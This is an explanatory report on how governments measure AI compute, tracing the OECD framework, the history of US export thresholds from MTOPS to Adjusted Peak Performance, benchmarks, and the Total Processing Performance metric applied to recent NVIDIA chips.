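# Designing AI compute recommendations that remain valid as hardware and networks change, including quantum computing

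## What compute frameworks measure and the aim of lasting recommendations

AI compute is the hardware and software used to train and run artificial intelligence systems, including processors, memory, storage and networking. Governments measure it to plan investment, compare themselves with other countries and decide which chips or AI models a rule should cover. Officials have to base these measures on the machines they know, but they or their successors later apply them to machines that nobody had designed at the time.

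Computers improve fast enough that a fixed performance threshold can become outdated within a few years. The OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023) reports that the fastest machine on the Top500 list of supercomputers ran at 1.75 quadrillion operations per second in November 2009 and 1,102 quadrillion in November 2022. That is roughly 630 times the speed. If a "leading" computer had been defined in 2009 as one that passes a single quadrillion operations per second, the definition would have identified the top of the field at the time, but by 2022 it would have included machines with less than a thousandth of the leader's speed.

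### The parts of an AI computing system

The processor does the arithmetic. Ordinary computers use a central processing unit (CPU), which handles many kinds of task. AI work consists largely of the same few calculations repeated on very large sets of numbers, so developers use accelerators, chips specialised for those calculations. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first made for drawing images, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs).

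Memory holds the numbers a processor is working on, and the processor sits idle whenever memory cannot deliver them quickly enough. Storage keeps the larger body of training data and the finished models. The largest jobs need thousands of chips, which exchange data over the interconnect, the links between chips, machines or data centres. Software divides the job and turns it into instructions for each chip. The OECD calls the whole arrangement a "stack" because each layer depends on the ones beneath it.

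It is hard to measure compute with a single number because processor speed describes a system well only while memory, interconnect and software keep pace. Adding up the speeds of separate machines is also a problem. The OECD warned that ten supercomputers are not equivalent to one larger machine with the same total speed, since a single workload cannot run across all ten.

Location matters too. A data centre is a building full of computers, with the power and cooling they need. Cloud services rent out these computers over a network, so the customer and the hardware may be in different countries. The edge is all computing outside the data centre, from phones and cameras to self-driving trucks.

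The same hardware can be used for both training and inference. Training builds a model from data by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers. Inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer a question. A training run takes far more computing than a single inference, but developers train a model only a few times and users may run it for years. The OECD concluded that inference typically takes more computing over a system's lifetime. One large cloud provider, which the OECD did not name, estimated that its business customers spent 3 to 4.5% of their computing budgets on AI training and 4 to 4.5% on inference. A measure confined to training would have missed about half of that AI spending. The estimate predates the spread of "reasoning" models, which do much more computing at the time of use.

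### Amount of work and speed

The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication or an addition. "Floating-point" refers to a way of storing numbers that resembles scientific notation, with a sign, a string of digits and an exponent. A count of FLOP measures an amount of work. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures speed. The two are related as distance is to kilometres per hour:

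amount of work (FLOP) = average speed (FLOP/s) × time (seconds)

*AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper that models competition between states over AI, treats total operations (FLOP) as a stock and operations per second (FLOP/s) as a flow, and shows how to convert between them. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a machine that sustains one petaFLOP/s (10^15 operations per second) for a day performs 86,400 petaFLOP, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

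People often confuse the amount of computation with its speed, partly because they write "FLOPs" or "FLOPS" for both. The online discussion *Avoid the abbreviation FLOPs* includes a real example, in which someone compared a human brain at "10^16 flops" with the training of the language model GPT-3 at "10^23 flops" and concluded that GPT-3 needed ten million times more than the brain. The brain figure is a speed and the GPT-3 figure is an amount. On those numbers, training took as much work as the brain does in ten million seconds, a little under four months. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI compute, added that readers had often mistaken his own group's training figures for speeds. Specialist bodies make the same mistake. The executive summary of the OECD guide explains a "number of mathematical operations" as operations per second. This confusion is a nuisance in a planning document, but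 in a law it would change who has to comply, because a slow machine can reach any total if it runs for long enough, while a limit on speed applies even to a machine that has never been switched on.

Even a correctly labelled count depends on conventions. A teaching slide, Netlib's *Terms*, counts an addition or a multiplication as one operation, a division or a square root as four and a logarithm as eight. For AI, the number format matters more. Computers represent each number with a fixed quantity of bits, traditionally 32, and current chips also accept 16, 8 or 4. Using fewer bits reduces precision but allows more operations per second. The technical reference page *peak FLOPS* lists one NVIDIA H100 accelerator at about 67 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers in its vector units and about 989 trillion on 16-bit numbers in its matrix units. The second figure is nearly fifteen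 times the first, so a speed in FLOP/s means little without the number format.

### The OECD's framework

The OECD began working on how to measure national AI compute in 2021. In the OECD's *Measuring compute capacity*, the task force explained that this work began because many governments had published national AI strategies without knowing how much computing power they had or would need. Some officials assumed they could buy computing power the way they buy ordinary IT services.

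Keith Strier, the task force's chair and an executive at the chip designer NVIDIA, set out the plan of work in *OECD AI Compute Taskforce*. He wanted a framework for officials with no training in data science, and wrote that it "does not aim to be exhaustive". Its development was to be guided by what countries could practically collect and keep collecting. One option was to sort a country's AI systems into broad performance classes and count the systems in each class, without adding up their speeds. Strier acknowledged that this would give less specific results but thought it would be easier to use.

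The work continued in an Expert Group on AI Compute and Climate, which Strier co-chaired. Between April 2021 and April 2022 the group held eight meetings, interviewed more than 25 experts and ran a survey. The OECD published the outcome in 2023 as the guide already mentioned, the Blueprint for short. It puts three questions to a government:

- How much AI compute does the country have?
- How much does it need?
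- How does it compare with other countries?

A government can inventory the compute it has in whatever terms suit it. To estimate how much it needs, it must forecast demand, which depends on models that do not exist yet. Comparing countries requires all of them to count in the same way and to change their method at the same time.

The OECD defined AI compute as one or more "stacks of hardware and software" that support specialised AI workloads "in an efficient manner". The definition names no chip, speed or number format, so new hardware does not make it obsolete, and what counts as efficient changes with the technology. For the same reason, nobody can calculate anything from it. The OECD group reported that it could not define an "all-encompassing unit of AI compute" because the stacks vary so much in their components and configuration. FLOP/s and standard speed tests measure how one system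 performs, but in the group's view they do not fully measure a nation's capacity, let alone its needs.

The Blueprint offers three headings instead of a unit. Capacity covers the availability and use of compute. Effectiveness covers people, policy, innovation and access, since a country can own excellent machines but lack the engineers to run them well. Resilience covers security, sovereignty and sustainability. Only capacity resembles a quantity, and even there the OECD mostly supplied questions and possible indicators. Some questions concern ageing, such as which hardware advances officials expect next and what share of the country's current compute they estimate could become outdated. The Blueprint therefore relies on governments to keep asking these questions, and contains no formula that would update itself. *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*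 describes how the OECD has since begun to collect its own data by counting cloud providers' regional sites.

The Expert Group also said its recommendations should be comprehensive, "accessible to technical and non-technical audiences, and dynamic and time-proof". They should allow for faster processors, larger memory, next-generation networks and quantum computing. Quantum computing differs from the other items because FLOP do not describe the kind of work a quantum computer does, whereas a faster processor does more of the operations that officials already count.

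A recommendation can reasonably be called time-proof if it continues to serve its purpose and remains comparable as technology changes, whether or not officials revise its numbers. A threshold may therefore be time-proof even if a regulator updates it every year, since one left unchanged for a decade may no longer serve its purpose.

"Comprehensive" is the more surprising word, because the 2021 plan explicitly did not aim to be exhaustive. The aim became broader, but the tools changed little. The Blueprint repeats the idea of counting systems by class in nearly the same terms, again noting that this is less specific and more user-friendly. A fuller measure also has more parts that can go out of date and requires more data from countries. Only 27% of respondents to the group's survey said they had metrics and tools to measure their AI compute.

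### Planning and legal rules

The OECD designed its framework for planning, while other public bodies use compute measures to decide when a legal duty begins. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes how governments can use compute to see who is developing advanced AI, influence who gets the resources to do so, and enforce rules. The first two depend mainly on an inventory of compute. Enforcement usually needs a threshold, and someone must be able to tell whether a chip or model exceeds it. Reporting duties involve both planning and thresholds, because the information helps with planning and the duty to provide it starts at a threshold.

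The best-known lines of this kind are compute thresholds for AI models. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) records that the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is in force, that a US executive order setting one at 10^26 FLOP has been revoked, and that both count training compute but not inference.

The two uses explain why two documents seem to disagree. Sastry and colleagues listed among the attractions of compute that people can easily measure, report and verify it, while the OECD found measurement "particularly challenging". Heim contributed to both, so the difference is unlikely to come from opposing views. Counting the chips in a shipment, or the operations in one training run, is a bounded task with an identifiable company responsible. Adding up everything in a country that could support AI, across owners, borders and types of machine, is a much larger task. Even for the bounded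 task, "easily" is too strong, because a chip's rated speed depends heavily on the number format.

Planners and regulated companies also need different things from a measure of compute. A planner can work with a rough figure, compare several indicators and correct them the next year. A company subject to a rule needs to know in advance whether it applies, which favours a single number and a fixed method of counting. The company may also have reason to stay just under the threshold. Frequent revision therefore helps planners but can leave companies unsure whether a rule applies to them. Sastry and colleagues nevertheless advised governments to review periodically which computing technologies they control.

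### What goes out of date

Three parts of a measure can age separately: the unit, the number set in that unit, and the boundary of what officials count.

FLOP becomes outdated as a unit when it no longer tracks useful work. Shorter number formats have already weakened this link, since a 4-bit operation and a 32-bit operation each count as one. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) raises the possibility that future AI systems will do most of their work without floating-point arithmetic, on chips built for some other data format. This is speculative, and such hardware may never arrive. If it did, a very capable machine would have a low FLOP count, and no adjustment to a FLOP threshold would fix the problem.

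A compute threshold can become outdated even when its unit still measures the same thing. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's summary of expert findings, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. As larger runs become common, more models exceed a threshold fixed at that level, whether or not legislators meant the rule to cover so many.

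The boundary of a measure is the easiest part to overlook, because the reported figure may look as reliable as ever. Strier repeated a prediction that 80% of the world's AI compute would move to the edge within a few years. The task force nonetheless chose to begin with data centres, since counting across trillions of connected devices was impractical. That was reasonable, but had the prediction come true, the measure would have covered only a fifth of the world's AI compute. Ownership also makes the boundary unclear. The OECD left open whether compute is "domestic" when a foreign company owns it, or when it is in another country and local users rent it. Much hardware also serves AI only part of the time. The OECD cited a Google study in which machine learning took less than 15% of the company's energy use between 2019 and 2021. That share can rise without any new buildings, so a count of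 data centres would miss the increase.

Fixing one part of a compute framework does not fix the others. If a regulator raises a training threshold tenfold, a developer can still improve a model by having it compute for longer on each question, and that computation adds nothing to the total counted under the law.

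## How US computer export thresholds aged, 1993 to 2006

US export controls on fast computers are probably the longest completed test of a compute measure in policy. Exporters needed a government licence to ship computers above a set speed to certain countries. Officials raised this threshold repeatedly, and in 2006 they also replaced the unit used to measure speed.

The US controlled computer exports to keep machines that could help design weapons away from countries of concern without blocking ordinary trade. The Commerce Department issued the licences, and its Bureau of Export Administration, later renamed the Bureau of Industry and Security, wrote the rules. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for the US Congress, describes the controls before the 1990s as fairly simple, because only a few supercomputers existed and US firms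 made almost all of them.

### How CTP worked

The unit was Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Manufacturers calculated it from a machine's specifications, without running a test program. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) sets out three steps:

1. Find the speed of each computing element, typically an arithmetic unit inside a processor. For floating-point work, this is the rate of additions or of multiplications, whichever is higher. Whole-number additions count for a third as much.
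2. Adjust for the number format by multiplying the speed by 1/3 + (bits ÷ 96). A 64-bit operation gets full credit, a 32-bit operation two-thirds and a 16-bit operation half.
3. Combine the elements. The fastest counts in full, and each of the others adds a fraction of its speed.

The fraction depended on how the elements were connected. If the elements did not share memory, the 2nd to the 32nd counted for 75% of their speed, the 33rd to the 64th for 60%, the 65th to the 256th for 45%, and any others for 30%. A machine with 300 identical elements and fast links would have scored about 143 times as much as one element. These reductions roughly allowed for the time that processors lose when they exchange data.

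Slow links generally reduced the score further, but the formula gave full credit to any link that carried at least 20 megabytes per second. The bureau kept that figure when it reprinted the formula in 2006. By then, a separate control on external links between computers started at 1.25 gigabytes per second, more than sixty times as fast, so the test for slow links probably had little effect on advanced machines.

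The 1994 rules also barred exporters from adding together processors connected by local area networks or by software, so a room of networked office computers had no combined CTP, however much work it could do.

### The thresholds and the reasons for raising them

In 1996 the US government sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 1, mostly Western Europe and Japan, faced no limit. Tier 2 included South Korea and much of Latin America, while Tier 3 included China, India, Russia and Israel. The government essentially prohibited exports of fast computers to Tier 4 countries, such as Iran and North Korea.

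| Date | Level (MTOPS) | What the level applied to |
|---|---:|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Definition of a high-performance computer |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| January 1996 | 10,000 | Tier 2 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Tier 3, civilian buyers |
| January 1996 | 2,000 | Tier 3, military buyers |
| August 1999 | 20,000 | Tier 2 |
| August 1999 | 12,300 | Tier 3, civilian buyers |
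| January 2000 | 6,500 | Tier 3, military buyers |
| February 2000 (announced) | 33,000 | Tier 2 |
| February 2000 (announced) | 20,000 | Tier 3, civilian buyers |
| October 2000 | 45,000 | Tier 2 |
| October 2000 | 28,000 | Tier 3, civilian and military buyers |
| January 2001 (announced) | 85,000 | Tier 3; Tiers 1 and 2 merged |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | Tier 3 |
| December 2003 | 190,000 | General control list, previously 28,000 |

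The last two rows both list 190,000 MTOPS, but for different controls. The 2002 change let exporters ship faster machines, up to that speed, to Tier 3 under a licence exception, which waives the licence for a controlled item on certain conditions. The 2003 change removed machines up to that speed from the main control list, so they needed a licence only for embargoed and sanctioned destinations.

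The 1994 level was a compromise with Japan, the other main producer of supercomputers. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that the United States had wanted 2,000 MTOPS and Japan accepted only 1,500.

Two years later, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) gave a commercial and a military reason for its thresholds. Officials expected computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to be widely available within two years, and they found that machines at 10,000 MTOPS and above had a significant number of strategic uses. They wanted the policy to stay effective for 18 to 24 months, but the next increase came after three and a half years.

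From then on, the published reasons were mostly about availability. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) called computers of 6,500 MTOPS or less "uncontrollable" because they were widely sold. The bureau's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) justified 28,000 MTOPS as a "realistic and enforceable" level on similar grounds. It also ended the separate military limit, because buyers everywhere could now get the parts to build or upgrade larger machines. Officials had promised to review the levels every six months.

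The Bureau of Export Administration (2002) attributed the rise to 190,000 MTOPS to rapid technological advances. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, Intel's Itanium chip reportedly prompted the change, since a popular server configuration with 32 of these processors would score 190,000. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a review by Congress's audit office, called for more thorough analysis. IT World Canada reported that the auditors found only one of ten companies surveyed had such a server, so the servers had not become widely available as predicted. Officials had waited too long to raise the threshold after 1996, but in 2002 they raised it ahead of the market. For the 2003 change, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2003) cited revisions agreed by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls.

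The civilian limit for Tier 3 rose about 27-fold between January 1996 and March 2002, but other numbers in the same regulations hardly changed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) admitted that officials had repeatedly overlooked an exemption for computers of 500 MTOPS or less. No computer that slow was still under national security controls. An anti-terrorism control still began at 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of an Intel 386 chip from the 1980s, although most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS.

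Legal procedure also caused delays. A 1997 defence law required exporters to notify the government before shipping computers above a set speed to Tier 3. Changes to that notification level took effect only 180 days after the President reported them to Congress. In late 2000, an exporter could ship a 20,000-MTOPS computer to Tier 3 without applying for a licence but still had to give notice, because the notification level remained at 12,500 MTOPS until February 2001. Congress cut the waiting period to 60 days in October 2000.

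### The audit of December 2000

GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found the export control system "ineffective". The President had revised the requirements five times since 1993, most recently by setting the Tier 3 limit at 28,000 MTOPS. But advisers to the Commerce Department had reported in May 1999 that clusters, which are groups of separate computers working together on one problem, reached about 70,000 MTOPS using readily available parts. Because the rules covered individual machines, a buyer could import many small computers without a licence and connect them. One of the clusters pictured in the report was at a research centre in India, a Tier 3 country.

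The 70,000 figure is approximate. GAO warned that multiplying one machine's score by the number of processors ignores the time needed to distribute tasks and exchange results. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated that clusters performed up to about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers. Connecting the machines added only 10 to 30% to their cost, but running a cluster took much more manual work. A limit on individual machines might still have been effective for problems that could not be split among separate computers.

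GAO also reported that government and industry experts agreed MTOPS was outdated. The score depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and ignored the time needed to fetch data from memory. GAO said the score also ignored connection methods, but that criticism is slightly too harsh given the discount in the formula. Experts at a December 1997 meeting had still found the measure effective for a single computing element, but warned that a delivered system's performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two. They recommended re-evaluating any export control measure every two years.

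The auditors also objected that the President's report on the higher limits was incomplete. The law required him to describe all militarily significant uses of computers at each new level and assess their effect on national security. A government-sponsored study from 1998 had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, but the President's report covered only 22. Officials had explained which computers they could no longer control, but had not established what other countries could do with them.

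GAO recommended that an expert panel examine alternatives and that the Defense Department study possible countermeasures. The Energy Department supported the panel. Commerce and Defense broadly accepted GAO's criticism of MTOPS and its findings on clusters, but opposed both recommendations. Commerce said a panel would be counterproductive and unnecessary because agencies were already examining the issue. Defense said it was assessing alternatives and continuously monitored military threats. GAO asked both departments for evidence of a comprehensive study and received none.

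### Twelve alternatives

The audit's first appendix collects twelve ideas, and GAO did not assess whether any was feasible. A Commerce advisory committee had already considered three replacement metrics:

- **Counting processors.** A licence might be required for eight or more. This would be simple and would not need revision whenever chips became faster. However, the committee considered it no more accurate than MTOPS, and experts did not agree on what counted as one processor.
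- **Measuring power dissipation.** This compared watts per MTOPS with the size of the computer's box. The committee rejected it because equally capable machines could get different scores if they had different cases, power supplies or disk drives.
- **Using a common benchmark.** The committee suggested further study of Linpack, a standard speed test. The result changed with the operating system, which an exporter might not know. Industry representatives doubted that companies would agree on a test and said that designers could get around it.

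None of the three addressed clustering. The other nine ideas ranged from new ways of setting the limit to giving up on denial as the main defence.

| Idea | How it would work | Limits reported by GAO |
|---|---|---|
| Index to sales | Set the limit as a multiple of the speed of a mass-produced processor, or free a model after enough domestic sales | Possibly unreliable data; no basis in national security; government might not keep up |
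| Index to the Top500 list | Require a licence for machines fast enough to reach a chosen rank | None given |
| Tagging and remote monitoring | Attach a device that reports on the exported computer | Needs the buyer's cooperation; privacy concerns; high cost; tampering; cannot identify the application |
| Attainable performance | Rate the machine as if every processor slot were full | Buyers can still build clusters or install newer chips |
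| Cluster-level threshold | Raise the limit to what clusters can achieve, then revise it periodically | No consistent way to choose the level |
| Software controls | Restrict important programs or make them run only on authorised machines | Owners already protect sensitive programs; common software is too widely available |
| Interconnection controls | Restrict switches, interface cards and similar equipment | Cheap equipment is available worldwide |
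| Bandwidth controls | Use the data rate between processor and main memory, possibly with a processor count | Still under review, with few details |
| Military countermeasures | Prepare for other countries having better computers | A required annual assessment did not cover unlicensed machines |

GAO listed no drawback for the Top500 index, but it ranks computers by their Linpack results, so the objections to that benchmark also apply to the index. Interconnection controls addressed clusters most directly, but they required the cooperation of every country that made the equipment.

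The government could have removed the inconsistency by accepting that it could not control clusters and setting the threshold at their level. The increase to 85,000 MTOPS in January 2001 had much the same effect because it put the Tier 3 limit above the 70,000 MTOPS that GAO had reported a month earlier. President Clinton said at the time that he favoured ending the computer controls because no meaningful standard existed, but the law required him to keep them.

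Other experts wanted to abandon MTOPS. A 2001 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, concluded that no single parameter could adequately measure a system's performance, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. The Defense Science Board, a group of Pentagon advisers, considered software controls more reliable. Supporters of MTOPS replied that an imperfect measure was better than none, and that MTOPS gave everyone a common classification.

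### The replacement in 2006

Raising the threshold could stop ordinary servers from needing licences, but it could not fix cases where the unit ranked machines in the wrong order. Suppose two computers are equally good at scientific work, but one scores 200,000 MTOPS and the other 100,000 because the first is also fast at short-format operations. A threshold between those scores would require a licence only for the first. A threshold above 200,000 would exempt both, along with much more powerful machines of the second type.

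CTP had this problem by the early 2000s. Cheap processors had gained multimedia functions that performed many operations on short numbers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security found that counting these operations overstated scientific performance by up to a factor of two. CTP also arguably understated the performance of vector supercomputers, whose processors apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers. These expensive, specially ordered machines mattered most for national security, and the government still had some chance of controlling them.

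After a review in which the Defense and Energy departments assessed the government's own computing needs and tests, the United States proposed a new unit to the Wassenaar Arrangement. Members agreed to it in December 2005, and the US rule took effect in April 2006. Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) is measured in weighted teraFLOPS (WT), or trillions of weighted operations per second. The calculation is much shorter than the one for CTP:

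1. For each processor, count the floating-point additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more that it can complete in one clock cycle.
2. Multiply by the number of cycles per second to get the processor's rate, R.
3. Multiply R by a weight, W, of 0.9 for a vector processor or 0.3 for any other.
4. Add the results for all the processors.

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

For example, an ordinary processor that runs at 2 billion cycles per second, with four 64-bit operations per cycle, performs 0.008 trillion operations per second. Its APP is 0.0024 WT. A computer would need 313 of these processors, or 105 vector processors of the same speed, to exceed the new limit of 0.75 WT.

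The weights came from comparisons of the two types across a representative range of applications and from Linpack results. The bureau called 0.3 a "rough approximation". A processor that could not handle 64-bit numbers scored zero. This suited the scientific computing that officials had in mind, but US controls on AI chips now count low-precision operations again.

Officials had considered adding memory or interconnect bandwidth to the formula, or simply counting processors. They rejected these options because each either was hard to define or required more confidential data from manufacturers than CTP did. APP also dropped CTP's discount for large numbers of processors and summed the full weighted speeds of all of them. It described less of the machine than CTP had, but it was easier to calculate and better at identifying the computers that officials wanted to control.

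The new unit did not solve the problem of clustering, because exporters calculating APP were still not allowed to combine processors connected by local area networks or software. They did have to combine processors joined by specially designed hardware, so the rule could still cover specialised clusters. Officials took ordinary clusters into account when they set the threshold at 0.75 WT, which reflected the performance of Chinese clusters that were built from ordinary parts and already on the Top500 list.

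The bureau expected licence applications for high-performance computers to fall by about 90% over the next six months. That was a drop of only six applications, which implies about seven every six months under the old threshold.

Changing the unit made old and new thresholds hard to compare. To convert many of the lower limits, officials found a chip whose CTP matched the old figure, calculated its APP and rounded up. In one part of the regulations, 12,000 MTOPS became 0.003 WT, while in another, 28,000 MTOPS, a limit more than twice as high, became only 0.002 WT. The 190,000-MTOPS level became 0.75 WT for computers but 0.1 WT for the technology to develop and produce them. Some controls on microprocessors continued to use CTP.

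The APP threshold also had to rise as computers improved. In December 2009, Wassenaar members agreed to raise it, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. The President's report on the change, which US law required, went to Congress fourteen months later, in February 2011.

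## Processors: counting operations when number formats and chips change

APP counts only 64-bit arithmetic, but the largest gains in AI chips since 2006 have come in shorter number formats. Official measures use the speeds of different formats, and the choice of format can change which of two chips ranks higher.

### Why one chip has several speeds

Scientists who simulate weather or weapons often need 64-bit numbers, because small rounding errors build up over millions of steps. AI models tolerate much less precise numbers, which have fewer bits. These numbers take up less memory and need smaller multiplication circuits, so designers can fit more of those circuits on a chip.

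*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces how NVIDIA adopted shorter number formats. The company built 16-bit arithmetic into its chips in 2016 and a year later added tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply whole grids of numbers at once. The first version multiplied two four-by-four grids and added a third, performing 64 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle. Later versions handled larger grids and shorter formats, down to 4 bits in 2024.

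Speed on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years, while speed on 64-bit numbers doubled every 2.05 to 3.79 years. Switching to a smaller format partway through a series produces a faster rate than either. "Huang's law", a popular description of GPU progress named after NVIDIA's chief executive, compares 16-bit speeds on older chips with 4-bit speeds on newer ones. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that this made progress look nearly twice as fast as they estimated.

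A chip's rating is its number of cores multiplied by the operations each core performs per clock cycle and by the number of cycles per second. The reference page *peak FLOPS* uses the H100 as an example. The chip has 528 tensor cores, each performing 1,024 operations per cycle on 16-bit numbers, and runs at 1.83 billion cycles per second, which gives about 989 trillion operations per second. Real programs run more slowly than this peak.

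Data sheets often list twice a chip's ordinary speed because they count operations the chip skips. Since 2020, NVIDIA's tensor cores have been able to skip zeros when at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero, and NVIDIA counts the skipped operations as if the chip had performed them. NVIDIA lists the H200, a version of the H100 with larger and faster memory, at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second. *HPC Datasheet NVIDIA H200* (2024), a copy of the data sheet published by the reseller AMAX, footnotes this figure "With sparsity". The speed on ordinary "dense" data is half that, about 989.5 trillion. An official who compares one chip's sparse figure with another's dense figure will misjudge their relative speed by a factor of two.

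### What the benchmarks measure

A benchmark measures speed on a specified task instead of relying on the theoretical peak. The Top500 list uses Linpack, which solves a large set of simultaneous equations in 64-bit arithmetic. For n equations this takes roughly ⅔n³ operations, so dividing that number by the running time gives a speed in FLOP/s.

TOP500 lists Nano 4, a Taiwanese system built with H200s, at 81.55 petaFLOP/s on Linpack, which is 69% of its listed peak of 117.92. That peak equals 1,760 H200s at 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second each, and we can calculate the machine's other ratings from that chip count.

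| Rating of Nano 4 | PetaFLOP/s |
|---|---:|
| Linpack result, 64-bit | 81.55 |
| Peak, 64-bit | 117.92 |
| Peak, 16-bit, dense | 1,742 |
| Peak, 8-bit, dense | 3,483 |
| Peak, 8-bit, with sparsity | 6,966 |

All five figures describe the same hardware, but the last is 85 times the first. AI developers care most about the 16-bit and 8-bit speeds, but a country that uses the Top500 to measure its compute will record only 64-bit speeds.

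Another test can change the ranking even at 64 bits. The HPCG Benchmark solves equations in which most of the values are zero, so processors spend more of their time fetching data than they do on Linpack. On the November 2025 list, the accelerated part of Spain's MareNostrum 5, which uses H100s, reached 0.5% of its peak on HPCG. AOBA-S, a Japanese machine with vector processors, reached 5.5%. MareNostrum was ten times as fast on Linpack, at 175.30 petaFLOP/s against 17.22, but the two nearly tied on HPCG, at 1.147 and 1.089 petaFLOP/s.

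The mixed-precision version of Linpack, HPL-MxP, is closer to AI work. It does most of the calculation in short formats, then corrects the answer repeatedly until it is as accurate as a 64-bit result. The organisers credit the machine with the same number of operations as in ordinary Linpack, so a higher score means that it finished sooner. The largest supercomputers have scored roughly ten times as high on HPL-MxP as on ordinary Linpack. However, far fewer operators submit results, and they may choose different short formats, so two scores can be based on different arithmetic.

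MLPerf, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, tests systems on actual AI models. It measures how long a system takes to train a specified model to a set quality, and tests inference separately. The results depend on memory, interconnect and software as well as the processor. MLCommons also replaces tasks as AI changes. In 2025 it retired a training test based on GPT-3 and introduced one based on Llama 3.1 405B, a newer language model from Meta. This keeps the benchmark relevant, but times on the old task can't be compared with times on the new one unless someone runs both on the same machine. Linpack results are comparable across decades, but the task resembles AI less and less.

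Export officials have avoided benchmarks for a different reason. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) required a rating to be easy to complete, independent of software, open to government audit and expressed as a single number. It noted that better compilers and tuning can double the speed of an application. If a licence depended on a benchmark, a software update could therefore push a previously legal chip over the export limit.

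### How TPP combines speed and format

Total Processing Performance (TPP), the unit in current US controls on AI chips, meets those four requirements and includes the number format in the score. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines it as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula doubles it because data sheets count each step as two operations. An exporter can therefore multiply the data sheet's dense speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits. If a chip accepts several formats, the highest score counts.

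The H200's 16-bit score is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. Its dense 8-bit speed is 1,979 trillion operations per second, and 1,979 × 8 is also 15,832. Halving the length of the numbers doubled the speed, so the score stayed the same.

Because TPP uses dense speeds, this chip can qualify for case-by-case review of exports to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced that review in January 2026 for some exports that officials had previously presumed they would deny. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and stay under a separate limit on memory bandwidth. The rule names the H200 as an example. If TPP used the sparse speeds on the H200's data sheet, the chip would score 31,664 and fail.

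Officials have also become less willing to rely on the data sheet. The 2023 rule used the highest speed the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure. Under the 2026 rule, an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment, and the exporter must explain any change in the model's specifications since its launch.

TPP is neutral between number formats only if speed doubles each time the bit length halves. NVIDIA broke that pattern with the B300 (Blackwell Ultra). The table gives dense speeds per chip in trillions of operations per second, calculated from NVIDIA's published figures for eight-chip systems and for the H200. For 64-bit numbers, it uses the fastest listed speed.

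| Format | H200 speed | H200 TPP | B200 speed | B200 TPP | B300 speed | B300 TPP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 64-bit | 67 | 4,288 | 37 | 2,368 | 1.25 | 80 |
| 16-bit | 989.5 | 15,832 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 2,250 | 36,000 |
| 8-bit floating-point | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 4,500 | 36,000 |
| 8-bit integer | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,500 | 36,000 | about 190 | about 1,500 |
| 4-bit | none listed | – | 9,000 | 36,000 | 13,500 | 54,000 |

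The B200 scores 36,000 in every format commonly used for AI. The B300 scores the same in 8-bit and 16-bit floating point but reaches 54,000 at 4 bits. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* likewise describes the chip as 1.5 times as fast as the B200 at 4 bits and no faster in the longer formats. NVIDIA also sharply reduced the B300's 64-bit floating-point and 8-bit integer speeds, presumably to make room for 4-bit circuits.

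Because the highest score counts, the B300's official TPP is 50% above the B200's. A company that runs finished models in 4-bit arithmetic may get much of that improvement, but a developer who trains in 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic gets none. If a regulator set a limit at 40,000, NVIDIA could in principle bring the B300 under it by disabling the 4-bit mode, without slowing 8-bit training. Today's limits are too low for this to matter, since both Blackwell chips exceed 21,000 in several formats.

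### The same chips under the 2006 rule

APP ignores everything except the first row of the table, and gives vector processors a higher weight than others. The guide's definition of a vector processor requires, among other things, at least eight registers that each hold 64 or more numbers. It is not obvious how a modern GPU fits that description, so these calculations use the lower weight of 0.3 for both chips:

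- H200: 67 × 0.3 = 20.1 WT
- B300: 1.25 × 0.3 = 0.375 WT

The H200 is about 54 times as powerful as the B300 when measured by APP, but the B300 is 3.4 times as powerful when measured by TPP. A single B300 would fall below the 0.75 WT limit that officials set in 2006, but would exceed it with the vector weight of 0.9.

APP still ranks these chips sensibly for its original purpose, since a laboratory that simulates nuclear explosions in 64-bit arithmetic would much prefer the H200. Problems arise when someone uses the score as a general measure of computing power, or assumes that a chip too weak for one purpose is harmless for another.

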